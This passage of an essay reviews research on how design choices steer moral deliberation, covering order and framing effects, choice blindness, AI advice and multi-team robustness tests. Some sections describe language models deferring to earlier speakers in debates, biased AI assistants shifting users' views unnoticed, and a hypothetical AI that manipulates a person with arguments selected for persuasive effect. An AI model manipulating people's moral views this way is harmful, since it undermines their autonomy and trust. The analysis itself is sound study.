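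Moral judgments can also depend on whether people see the options together. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants, who judged two cases of killing one person to save others, a direct killing that saved many people and an indirect killing that saved only a few. People who judged the cases separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who saw them side by side rated the indirect killing as worse. Perhaps the number of lives saved means little to people without another number to compare it with. Similarly, participants could rank moral views differently if their reading list sets the views against each other than if it devotes a week to each.

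### Order and wording

The best-known evidence on the effect of presentation order uses the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people find pushing worse. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) varied the order of such cases for 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor.

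Participants rated each action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Those who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral. Those who had already judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, on the bad side. Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Order also affected whether people saw any moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first.

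Changing the wording had a larger effect. Some participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of 800 people from a disease and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same choice described by how many people would die, and some read a similar story about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the text described people being saved, and 79 per cent when it described people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

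The philosophers were no less susceptible than the others, and neither familiarity with the problems nor a previously stable opinion detectably reduced the effect. Perhaps participants were interpreting the text sensibly, since the safe programme really is more attractive in that wording if "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario people saw, but answers there moved towards people's choices in the first. They would also have expected a smaller effect among experts, who presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

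Framing effects are usually smaller than this. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments (49,564 participants) comparing positive descriptions, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. In experiments where each person saw only one version, the average difference was half a standard deviation. It fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect. With an effect of that size, if half of a group approves of something under one wording, about 59 per cent would approve under the other, which could still decide a close vote.

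In an earlier analysis, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) concluded more optimistically that framing leaves about 80 per cent of moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues object that the analysis left out many studies and drew the figure from differences between groups. As with the two environments, a difference between groups gives only the minimum number of people who would answer differently under a different framing.

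A month of reflection would probably end in a general conclusion, so it matters whether the order of cases also changes the principles people accept. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that it did when they asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of another pair of cases, the gap grew to 70 against 28 per cent.

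The 2015 study did not reproduce this. Among philosophers, 59 per cent accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing Push or Drop first. The margin of error excludes a gap as large as the original 16 points, at least under the new conditions, which differed from the earlier ones in several ways. Only 66 philosophers saw a version close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. The choice of example still had some effect on principles. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 per cent called harming someone face to face morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen Push. Overall, there is strong evidence that order changes judgments of particular cases, but only weak evidence that it changes general principles.

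Designers could warn participants about order effects. Schwitzgebel thought a warning might reduce these effects, but it might also strengthen people's wish to be consistent, and so make them stick more closely to their first judgments. He added that even if warnings made people's answers stable, those answers could be wrong.

### Time to think

Half of the participants in the 2015 study received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds for the first trolley case, but order and wording affected them just as much. This shows that a brief pause isn't enough to remove these effects, but it is weak evidence about a month of reflection with readings, company and sleep.

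Studies of quick and slow thinking have produced conflicting evidence on whether time changes moral judgments. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which people's choices depended on whether they decided intuitively or deliberately, and on whose perspective they took. Intuitive decisions were more likely to follow moral rules than to weigh outcomes. Rehren, however, pooled experiments that pushed people towards one way of thinking or the other in dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. The average effect was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, even when Rehren looked only at the dilemmas that supposedly suit the test best. On this evidence, designers have little reason to expect that simply giving participants more time would favour a particular moral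 view.

### Who speaks first

The order of speakers in a discussion may matter as well as the order of arguments. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models this mathematically. Each member of a group begins with a private estimate of some number. The first speaker announces theirs, and everyone else moves halfway towards it because they trust the speaker exactly as much as themselves. The second speaker then announces their updated estimate, everyone else moves halfway towards that, and so on for several rounds.

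The group always reaches agreement in this model, but earlier speakers have more influence over the result. With three people, the first speaker's original estimate gets a weight of 4/7, the second's 2/7 and the third's 1/7. Suppose three participants are deciding how much a future person's interests should count, on a scale where 100 means the same as a living person's. They start at 90, 50 and 10, which average 50. They agree on about 67 if they speak in that order and about 33 if they speak in the reverse order. In larger groups whose members all trust each other equally, the first speaker's weight is always just over half.

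Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also ran simulations in which some members were more reliable than others. The first speaker could still have an outsized influence when everyone else was more reliable, although the effect shrank if members could judge one another's reliability accurately. The researchers searched intensively but found no established empirical evidence that real groups behave this way. Real people may be less compliant than the simulated members, who move halfway towards each speaker's view even if that speaker is partly repeating the first. Organisers could still easily reduce the risk by having everyone write down a view before anyone speaks.

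### Advisers that hear one another

Speaking order clearly affects some language models. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had divided readers most. In the parallel format, two models gave verdicts at the same time, then saw each other's reasoning and could revise. In the sequential format, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own.

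GPT and Claude agreed in the first round on 66 per cent of the dilemmas when they answered in parallel, almost 90 per cent when Claude went first, and only about 40 per cent when GPT went first. A team that tested GPT only in parallel would have concluded that it was hard to influence. In that format, GPT changed its initial verdict in 3 per cent of debates with Claude and under 1 per cent of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. But in the sequential format, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by almost nine. Such votes made hardly any difference to Claude's choices.

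The verdicts also depended on the choice of model and the instructions. Before any discussion, GPT's verdict was that the person who wrote the post was not at fault in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for Claude and just over 50 per cent for Gemini. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to give more weight to reaching agreement, GPT changed its verdict five times as often in discussions with Claude and eighteen times as often in discussions with Gemini.

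The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer models had replaced all three they tested by the time the paper came out. The results are also not direct evidence about people. A model may copy an earlier verdict because its training made it agreeable, while a person may defer out of politeness or respect for someone's experience. The study is relevant to protected reflection because participants would probably consult AI advisers. If three advisers answer in turn and all agree, a participant may think she has heard three opinions when the second and third mostly repeated the first. Designers can prevent this by having the advisers answer separately.

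### Whether deliberation favours one side

All of these features could vary between environments, and their effects might cancel out over many environments, but the effects of a tendency built into deliberation itself would not. Critics on both the right and the left have suspected such a tendency. The American judge Richard Posner saw deliberative democracy as a power grab by articulate people, and the economist Dean Baker called a series of forums on the US budget a propaganda exercise.

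Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for such a tendency in *Is Deliberation Neutral?* They collected 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Participants had significantly changed their minds on each statement. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed five values: liberalism, cosmopolitanism, sustainability, egalitarianism and collectivism. The researchers then checked whether statements that expressed a value more strongly also gained more support, measured in percentage points.

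They found no general movement to the left or right, with a correlation of 0.02 for liberalism. Support moved slightly towards cosmopolitan statements, which treat issues as crossing national borders. The correlation was 0.21, so cosmopolitanism accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how opinions changed. The correlations for egalitarianism and collectivism were weaker, at 0.17 and 0.11. The paper reports both as marginally significant, but with 65 statements a correlation of 0.11 would arise by chance about one time in five, so the label looks like an error for collectivism. Sustainability, which the researchers define as protecting the welfare of future generations, had a correlation of minus 0.13, which was not significant. Of these values, sustainability is the closest to the question about people in a thousand years, and its result gives no sign that deliberative polls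 push participants towards answering yes.

These results can't rule out small effects, because the sample was too small to detect them reliably. The sample also left out every statement on which opinion hadn't changed significantly, because the polls' organisers hadn't published those. An average near zero is also compatible with strong influence in individual polls. If one set of briefing papers pushed participants to the left and another to the right, the correlation for liberalism could still be 0.02.

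If the movement towards cosmopolitan views is real, it could come from either bias or learning. Gastil and colleagues suggest how the format might bias participants. Participants are asked to listen to strangers and look for the common good, which may bring cosmopolitan and collectivist values to mind just before the final survey. Some conservative judgments, such as holding people responsible for their own misfortune, are also awkward to voice in a mixed group. Participants may instead have learned something about trade or foreign countries that would lead most people to a more cosmopolitan view.

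The effects were strongest for statements about matters of fact, such as whether free trade creates jobs. Among those 25 statements, the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Participants could have been learning, or the briefing papers could have contained more facts that supported one side. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which facts each participant had learned, and have people who disagree about the issue check what the papers left out. Gastil and colleagues had only the level of support before and after each poll, which would look the same in both cases.

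## Can participants tell whether they were steered?

The easiest way to check for design influence is to ask the participants. In an endorsement test, the organisers ask them at the end of the month whether they accept their verdict and the way they reached it. Participants have a strong claim to the final say because the values are theirs. If a woman answers yes to the question about future people, learns how the designers arranged the month and then says the answer isn't hers, the organisers should not report it as hers, whatever other checks it passes. Participants also know things that outsiders can't observe. For example, one may remember that she voted yes mainly because she wanted the discussion to end.

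This gives participants the authority to reject a verdict. But their acceptance is good evidence about the process only if they would notice being influenced. Researchers have tested whether people notice.

### Defending positions they had not taken

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9, then secretly reversed some of the statements. Some people rated general principles, while others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. When they turned back to the first page, a slip of paper with some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.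 The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which now appeared beside reversed statements.

Participants caught just under half of the switches, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the 160 participants, 69 per cent missed at least one switch, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had marked moments earlier. Participants missed switches even to views they had expressed strongly. The average unnoticed switch moved an answer by 4.4 points, and when an answer was at the very end of the scale, participants still missed almost a third of the switches. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

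Hall and colleagues' participants gave fluent, sincere reasons for views that those reasons had not produced. A good explanation from a participant in protected reflection is therefore weak evidence that the explanation led her to her verdict. This holds even though someone who has discussed future people for a month would surely notice if the organisers recorded her yes as a no.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people in such experiments notice the switch but say nothing. They asked 64 people to choose the more attractive of two pictures, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards, they could identify 83 per cent of the switches they had not objected to. Their pupils also widened when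 a switched picture appeared, whether or not they objected, which suggests surprise. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the switches were part of the experiment. In the second experiment, which used unfamiliar faces, participants could later identify only 29 per cent of the switches they had not objected to.

These choices concerned beauty, and Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to magic tricks. The procedure matters. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers switched people's political answers. Participants corrected 12 per cent of the switches when the researchers used a magic trick and 41 per cent in a less magical version, though the two versions also differed in other ways. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less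 confident about switched answers even when they didn't object to them.

Asking participants whether they were steered can reveal only the influences they noticed. Those who noticed an influence but kept quiet might be more willing to report it if someone unconnected with the environment collected answers in private. Organisers could also ask specific questions, such as whether a moderator seemed to prefer one side, because a hesitant participant can easily answer a general question about satisfaction without mentioning the influence.

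### Advice that people think they ignored

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers then showed Americans one of these answers alongside a trolley problem and asked for their own judgment. People leaned towards whichever advice they had read, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference.

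When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 per cent said yes. The researchers used the replies to work out how each person thought they would have judged without advice. The advice had been assigned at random, so these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they followed the advice, in most comparisons as strongly as the actual judgments did. Participants were more likely to see the influence in others, as only 67 per cent thought that the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

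The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 people who could later say what the advice was and who had given it, so the results may not hold for less attentive readers. In a follow-up with 1,925 people, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced many decisions but not all.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In one of the paper's experiments, 490 British participants first asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. It told someone with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. The chatbot later gave all participants the same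 advice about the dilemma. Those who had received useless advice trusted the chatbot less, but its advice about the dilemma changed their answers about as much as it changed the other participants' answers.

In the next experiment, with 663 people, the chatbot always recommended the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it. Another read the bare recommendation, padded out with a summary of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Judging by the averages, sensible reasons moved answers about 10 points towards selfishness, which was not significantly more than the bare recommendation did. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice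 that seems good enough, and stop when something is obviously wrong with it. Sensible reasons may have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect, but Krügel and colleagues also found that reasons made no difference in a test of 1,269 people (*Justification optional*, 2026).

Participants' accounts didn't match these results. Those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers had shifted no more than those of participants who read no reasons. All three groups agreed about equally that they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice, even though the absurd reasons had pushed people in the opposite direction. An endorsement test that asked whether the adviser's reasons were convincing might therefore measure only how good they sounded.

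The shifts were small, the dilemmas were minor, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. With a month to think, participants would have more time to examine an adviser's reasons, but they would also receive far more advice. People's opinions of advice may also be somewhat informative, since in experiments for a dissertation by Wolff, how helpful people found the advice predicted whether they revised their decisions.

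### One recommendation and then its opposite

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer relationship with an adviser. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises with either a human or a robot assistant. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to doing the reverse. Sacrificing the soldiers would lead to about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing the civilians to about 4 million.

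After the cadets had answered, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 of them changed their answer. When it then recommended minimizing *civilian* deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer. There was no detectable difference between the human and robot assistants.

The cadets' explanations changed along with their answers. After the first recommendation, cadets often cited the lower death toll, and after the second, the innocence of civilians and the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war. Cadets said they were just following the assistant in no more than 8 per cent of explanations at either stage. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice made cadets weigh the considerations differently, rather than obey without thinking. That may be right, since the considerations on both sides are serious. But given the chatbot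 experiments, the explanations can't show whether it is, because a cadet who had simply deferred might also have cited the death toll.

The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, and none that heard the recommendations in the opposite order. Some cadets might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. The second recommendation was also closer to what most of them had thought at first, which may be why so many accepted it. Even so, a cadet who took an endorsement test after the first recommendation could have given good reasons for one answer, then good reasons for a different answer a few minutes later. The test is more informative if participants take it after hearing the best case for the other side.

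### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

A careful observer could have spotted all of these influences, but Wei Dai worries about one that no observer would recognise. In an online discussion with Christiano, Dai imagines an attacker who tells an AI system to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name until Christiano adopts some moral theory and starts spreading it. The messages look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy. They may contain a false claim, but neither Christiano nor his own AI can find the error, because nobody has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy.

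Christiano replies that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts several natural-sounding messages and sends whichever one moves him furthest towards the theory. An equally capable AI on his side could see that the message pushes him that way, and after a few more it would notice a pattern. But Christiano also notes that his AI never sees the discarded drafts, so it may not be able to distinguish arguments selected for their effect from honest reasoning that happens to support the theory. Dai adds that an AI which treats unexpected changes of mind as suspicious would discourage genuine ones too, so moral progress would depend on what the AI expected people to think.

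Protected reflection would keep out this kind of attacker, but the designers would supply the adviser. If training had rewarded the adviser for conversations people found convincing, it might select arguments much as the attacker would, without anyone intending it to. Participants could check every step, find nothing wrong and sincerely endorse the process. Designers could partly address the weakness Christiano describes by saving the adviser's discarded drafts for critics to inspect. That would expose selection among the drafts, but not a slant they all shared.

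### Telling participants about the design

For a stronger endorsement test, organisers would disclose the design and then ask participants to vote again in secret. They would explain who chose the readings, what was left out, how the advisers were instructed and which other timetables were considered. They could also tell participants what people concluded in other environments.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested what happens when people are told about a default and then choose again. They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care near death. The form came with answers already ticked, either for prolonging life or for relieving suffering. Among people who weren't told about the defaults beforehand, 47 per cent chose to relieve suffering on specific treatments such as dialysis when that was the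 default, compared with 30 per cent when the default was to prolong life. The researchers then told them about the defaults, explained that others had received the opposite ones, and gave them a new form with nothing ticked. The gap shrank from 17 points to 11.

If disclosure were equally effective in the two-environment example, it would shrink the 30-point gap between the environments to about 20 points. Most participants would have kept their verdict with full knowledge of the design, yet the design would still account for a large difference. Passing this test shows that a verdict doesn't depend on participants being unaware of the design, but not that they would have reached the same verdict in another environment.

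In the hypothetical study, the defaults had no detectable effect on people's overall goal for their care, which for over three quarters of them was relief from suffering. They may have had firm views about the goal but not about feeding tubes. Loewenstein and colleagues note that defaults had a large effect even on the overall goals of seriously ill patients who filled in real forms, perhaps because these patients had less definite preferences than the highly educated people in that study. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 77 per cent of seriously ill patients kept comfort when it was the default, 57 per cent kept life extension when that was the default, and patients remained satisfied with their choices after learning about the defaults. A doctor interviewed by PBS suggested that such nudges have most effect where people have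 no deep preferences, as with a decision that most of them make only once. If a participant's values are this unsettled, she isn't necessarily making a mistake by keeping her verdict after disclosure.

Warnings about biased AI have had mixed results. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about controversial topics, some with an AI assistant whose suggested wording favoured one side. The attitudes of those who used the assistant moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, warnings partly protected people who were classifying items with a known correct answer.

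A warning can also make participants too sceptical. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the consensus among economists. So if many participants change their vote after disclosure, the environment may have steered them before, or the disclosure may be steering them now. Organisers could have a comparison group vote twice without any disclosure to see how many people change their minds anyway. They could also let critics of the environment write a second version of the disclosure. If participants abandon the verdict whichever version they read, the wording is less likely to be the cause.

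### Cross-examining the materials

Designers can't disclose an omission they never noticed, but critics who would prefer the opposite verdict have more reason to look for one. Before another vote, these critics could inspect the readings and question the designers and advisers in front of the participants. They might discover that the readings have three chapters on impartiality and only one on obligations to family.

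If participants abandon their verdict after hearing the critics, organisers learn more than they would from an unexplained change of mind, because the critics have identified a specific fault that the designers can repair and other people can check. If participants keep their verdict, it has survived the objections that motivated critics could find. That is little reassurance if the critics were weak, since almost any verdict would survive them, and the kind of argument that worries Dai could survive even strong critics.

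Hostile questioning could also unfairly discredit sound material. Landes and colleagues' participants turned against a recommendation when the reasons for it were ridiculous, so a skilled critic might turn participants against sound material by attacking one badly written paragraph. The cadets' behaviour suggests that participants may also side with whoever spoke last. Organisers should therefore invite critics from both sides, vary which side speaks last, and leave some days between the hearing and the vote.

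### Voting again after going home

Organisers could also ask participants to vote again after, say, a year of ordinary life. If the verdict stays the same, it didn't depend on the company in the country house, the absence of news or daily access to the adviser, though it could still be a lasting effect of the design. Experiments have given mixed results on how well such influences last. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review of research on consciousness, switching people's answers in a moral survey durably changed their attitudes. Rieznik and colleagues, who switched political answers, found no change in voting intentions.

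A change of mind is harder to interpret. Suppose support in the first environment's group falls from 70 to 55 per cent over the year. The environment's influence may have worn off. But participants have also returned to the advertising, persuasive AI and social pressure that the environment was meant to keep out, and these may have changed their minds. Or they may have changed their minds for good reason, as a participant might who learns something about obligations to family by spending the year caring for a sick parent.

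Surveying similar people who never took part would help. If their support also fell by 15 points, events in the outside world would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the environment's influence may have faded, or participants may have come home with unusual views and given in to relatives who disagreed. People who stayed at home faced no such pressure, so comparing the groups can't separate these two explanations. Bringing participants back to the country house for another vote wouldn't separate them either, because a return to yes could mean that they had escaped the pressure or that the house had influenced them again.

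### What endorsement can rule out

A participant's acceptance of the process is stronger evidence that she was not steered if steered participants accept it much less often than unsteered ones. If 85 per cent of unsteered participants and 80 per cent of steered participants would accept it, her acceptance multiplies the odds that she was not steered by only 1.06 (85 divided by 80). If disclosure and cross-examination reduced acceptance among steered participants to 50 per cent, the factor would be 1.7. The chatbot experiments suggest that asking people without these measures gives a factor closer to 1.06 than to 1.7, but nobody has measured these rates for anything like a month of reflection.

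A demanding endorsement test can rule out a verdict that participants would give up if they knew how the environment worked, or one based on errors that determined critics can find. It can't rule out an influence that has changed the standards participants use to judge the process, or an argument whose flaw nobody can detect. It also can't show what participants would have concluded in another environment.

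Asking participants whether they endorse the verdict is therefore more useful for rejecting it than for confirming it. If many participants disown the verdict in private, after a disclosure that both the designers and their critics consider fair, the organisers shouldn't present it as the participants' conclusion. Even if participants accept it, the organisers still need to find out what similar people would conclude in an environment that someone else built.

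## What happens when independent teams build the environment?

A robustness test shows directly what participants would have concluded in another environment. Several teams design environments for the same question without seeing each other's work, and the organisers randomly assign participants to them. If the results differ by more than chance allows, the designs are responsible. Nobody has run such a test on protected reflection. But researchers have run similar tests in moral psychology, with sessions of a few minutes, and several governments have put the same policy question to groups of citizens under different organisers.

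### How the test works

The coordinators, who should not design any of the environments, begin by fixing the question and the possible answers. If one team asked whether future people count equally and another asked whether they count at all, no one could tell whether the environments caused a difference in the results. A slanted question would bias the results from every environment in the same direction, so the coordinators should settle the wording with people who disagree about the answer.

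The coordinators then recruit teams and keep them apart. Environments are independent only if their teams share no plans, materials, advisers or other sources of error. The teams also shouldn't learn what earlier groups concluded, because they might design towards that result or away from it. If more teams apply than the budget allows, the coordinators can draw lots among the acceptable plans instead of picking the ones they like. The coordinators will need to set some minimum rules, such as a ban on false statements and a requirement that participants get enough sleep. But each rule removes a choice that some reasonable team might have made differently, so a long rulebook would make results agree more across environments than they otherwise would.

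Participants agree to take part before they know which environment they will enter, and a lottery then assigns them to one. If they could choose, parents of young children would prefer the environment that admits families, and parents may be more likely than other people to say that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. That environment would then produce fewer yes answers to the question about future people, even if nothing in it influenced anyone. A lottery spreads parents across all the environments, and does the same for every other trait, including those nobody has thought to measure.

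The groups will still differ by chance, but we can calculate how much to expect. If two groups of 100 come from a population that would split evenly, their results will be within 14 points of each other about 95 times in 100. The 30-point gap in the earlier example, between 70 and 40 per cent, is far outside that range.

This calculation assumes that people answer independently, but people who have spent a month together don't. Each environment therefore needs several groups that never meet, and the analysis has to account for how group members influence each other.

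Before the first participant arrives, the coordinators publish their analysis plan. It states which result matters most, how they will treat people who leave early, how they will calculate differences between environments and how much agreement will count as convergence. Without it, they could make these choices after seeing the results. If eight environments favoured yes and two favoured no, someone would probably find a reason to discount the two, such as weak moderators.

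Finally, the coordinators report the results of every environment, including any that went badly. If they left out environments with surprising verdicts, the results would look more consistent than they were.

### Measuring the spread

Even if the designs had no influence at all, ten environments would produce ten slightly different percentages. The between-design spread, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is the standard deviation of the true results across environments, after chance variation has been taken out. An environment's true result is the one it would produce with an unlimited number of participants. Because variances add up, a simple estimate comes from subtraction:

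τ² = variance of the observed results − variance expected from chance

Suppose the results of ten environments have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5. Then τ is the square root of 13² − 5², which is 12 points. If the true results follow a bell curve, about a third of them would be more than 12 points from the average.

Adding participants reduces chance variation but doesn't reduce τ. If τ is 12 points, the result from a single environment with 1,000 participants would typically differ from the average of all such environments by about 12 points. The average result from ten environments with 100 participants each would typically differ from it by about 4. For the same number of participants, it is therefore much better to have more designs.

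### Five questions and 64 designs

Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, put five research questions to 15 teams, up to 13 of which designed a study for each question. The questions were:

- Do people say that they have automatic prejudices?
- Do negotiators who open with an extreme offer lose the other side's trust?
- Do people think better of someone who keeps working without needing the money?
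- Do people object to performance-enhancing drugs more because a sports league bans them than because the law does?
- Are people who judge actions by duties happier than people who judge them by consequences?

Each question came from an unpublished study that had found an effect. The teams didn't see each other's plans, and except for those that included the original researchers, they didn't know the original studies' methods or results. The coordinators worded the questions neutrally so that nobody would design a study to confirm a particular answer. They then randomly assigned 7,500 Americans to the 64 sets of materials, so that each person completed one set for each question, and repeated this with another 7,500.

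For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. In the repeat, this happened for three of the five. The narrowest range of effects for any question ran from 0.37 standard deviations in one direction to 0.26 in the other.

Chance is a poor explanation for the differences between designs, because the designs mostly gave results similar to those of the first run when Landy and colleagues ran them again. Across the 64 designs, the effects in the two runs had a correlation of 0.92, although they were generally somewhat smaller the second time.

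All five original effects also reappeared when new participants saw the original materials, but three of the five had little or no support across the other teams' designs. The original questionnaire on prejudice, for example, asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they couldn't prevent. Landy and colleagues suspect that such qualifiers made it easy to agree. Other teams asked differently, and the average effect over all the designs was zero.

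Organisers cannot validate an environment just by running it again. If the organisers of the first environment repeated the month with new participants and got 70 per cent again, they would have good evidence that their environment produces that result, but they would still not know whether another team's would.

Averaging over the designs gave fairly clear support for two of the five claims. Extreme first offers reduced trust by 0.82 standard deviations, and working without needing to improved people's opinion of a person by 0.29. So a test can still reach a conclusion when results vary widely, if there are enough designs and most of them find effects in the same direction.

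### Forty-five tests of one idea

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) studied a single question, whether competition affects moral behaviour. Adam Smith thought that markets civilise people, Karl Marx expected the opposite, and recent experiments had given conflicting results. The coordinators received 95 designs and drew 50 at random, of which 45 reached data collection. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these 45 designs, about 400 to each. In each design, half of the participants faced competition.

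The teams studied the question in very different ways. In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those who were competing could earn a bonus by claiming to have beaten someone else. The team measured immorality by how much participants exaggerated. In another, people competed at moving sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, they competed for symbolic medals and then could pay a little to increase or reduce other players' money.

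On average, competition made behaviour very slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Huber and colleagues estimated the spread across designs, τ, at 0.19 using each team's own analysis and 0.17 using the same analysis for every design, which is about twice the average effect. With the uniform analysis, seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition does harm, and two that it does good. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly three designs in ten would show that competition *improves* behaviour, no matter how many participants they had.

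A team that ran only one of these studies could not have known this. Its statistics would have described the uncertainty from having 400 participants. Huber and colleagues calculate that including the choice of design roughly doubles the uncertainty.

### Why nobody could simply pick the best design

Designers who learn that other environments gave different verdicts may reply that theirs was better made. Both projects tested this claim. Before the data came in, each of Huber and colleagues' teams rated ten other designs from 0 to 10 on how informative they would be. The ratings explained almost none of the spread in results. The evidence of a spread was weaker among the better-rated half, but that half contained only about 22 designs, so it is hard to tell whether their results really agreed more.

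In Landy and colleagues' project, materials that independent scientists rated more highly tended to produce larger effects in the direction of the original studies, with a correlation of 0.31. But leaving out the 18 sets with the lowest ratings made little difference to the overall results. No team consistently got larger effects than the others, although the teams included both doctoral students and well-known professors.

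It is also hard to work out afterwards which choices caused the differences. Huber and colleagues sorted their designs by the kind of moral behaviour they measured, whether winners earned money and whether behaving badly helped people win. Together these three features explained at most about 6 per cent of the spread. The designs differed in many other ways, and one choice may matter only in combination with another. A robustness test is therefore a good way to estimate how much the designs matter, but to find out why, researchers need experiments that change one feature at a time, like those on moderators and the order of arguments.

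Uneven dropout was one of the few things that helped explain the results. In four of the 45 designs, participants dropped out of the competitive version and the ordinary version at different rates, and those four designs accounted for roughly a fifth of the spread. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but uneven dropout can undo that. In a month of reflection, people who find a strict timetable unbearable might go home in the first week, and the final verdicts would then omit their moral views. The coordinators should therefore ask for a provisional verdict on arrival and try to get a final one from everybody, including those who leave.

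Outsiders could partly predict the results from the materials alone. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to forecast the effect of each design. Their average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the results, and they had some success in predicting which designs for the *same* question would produce larger effects. Coordinators could get an early warning by showing the readings and timetables to people unconnected with the project and asking them what share of participants will say yes. If the forecasts differ a lot between two environments, at least one of them probably has a bias that outsiders can see. Similar forecasts would be much less reassuring, because the scientists' average forecasts varied far less than the actual results.

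### How far this applies to a month of reflection

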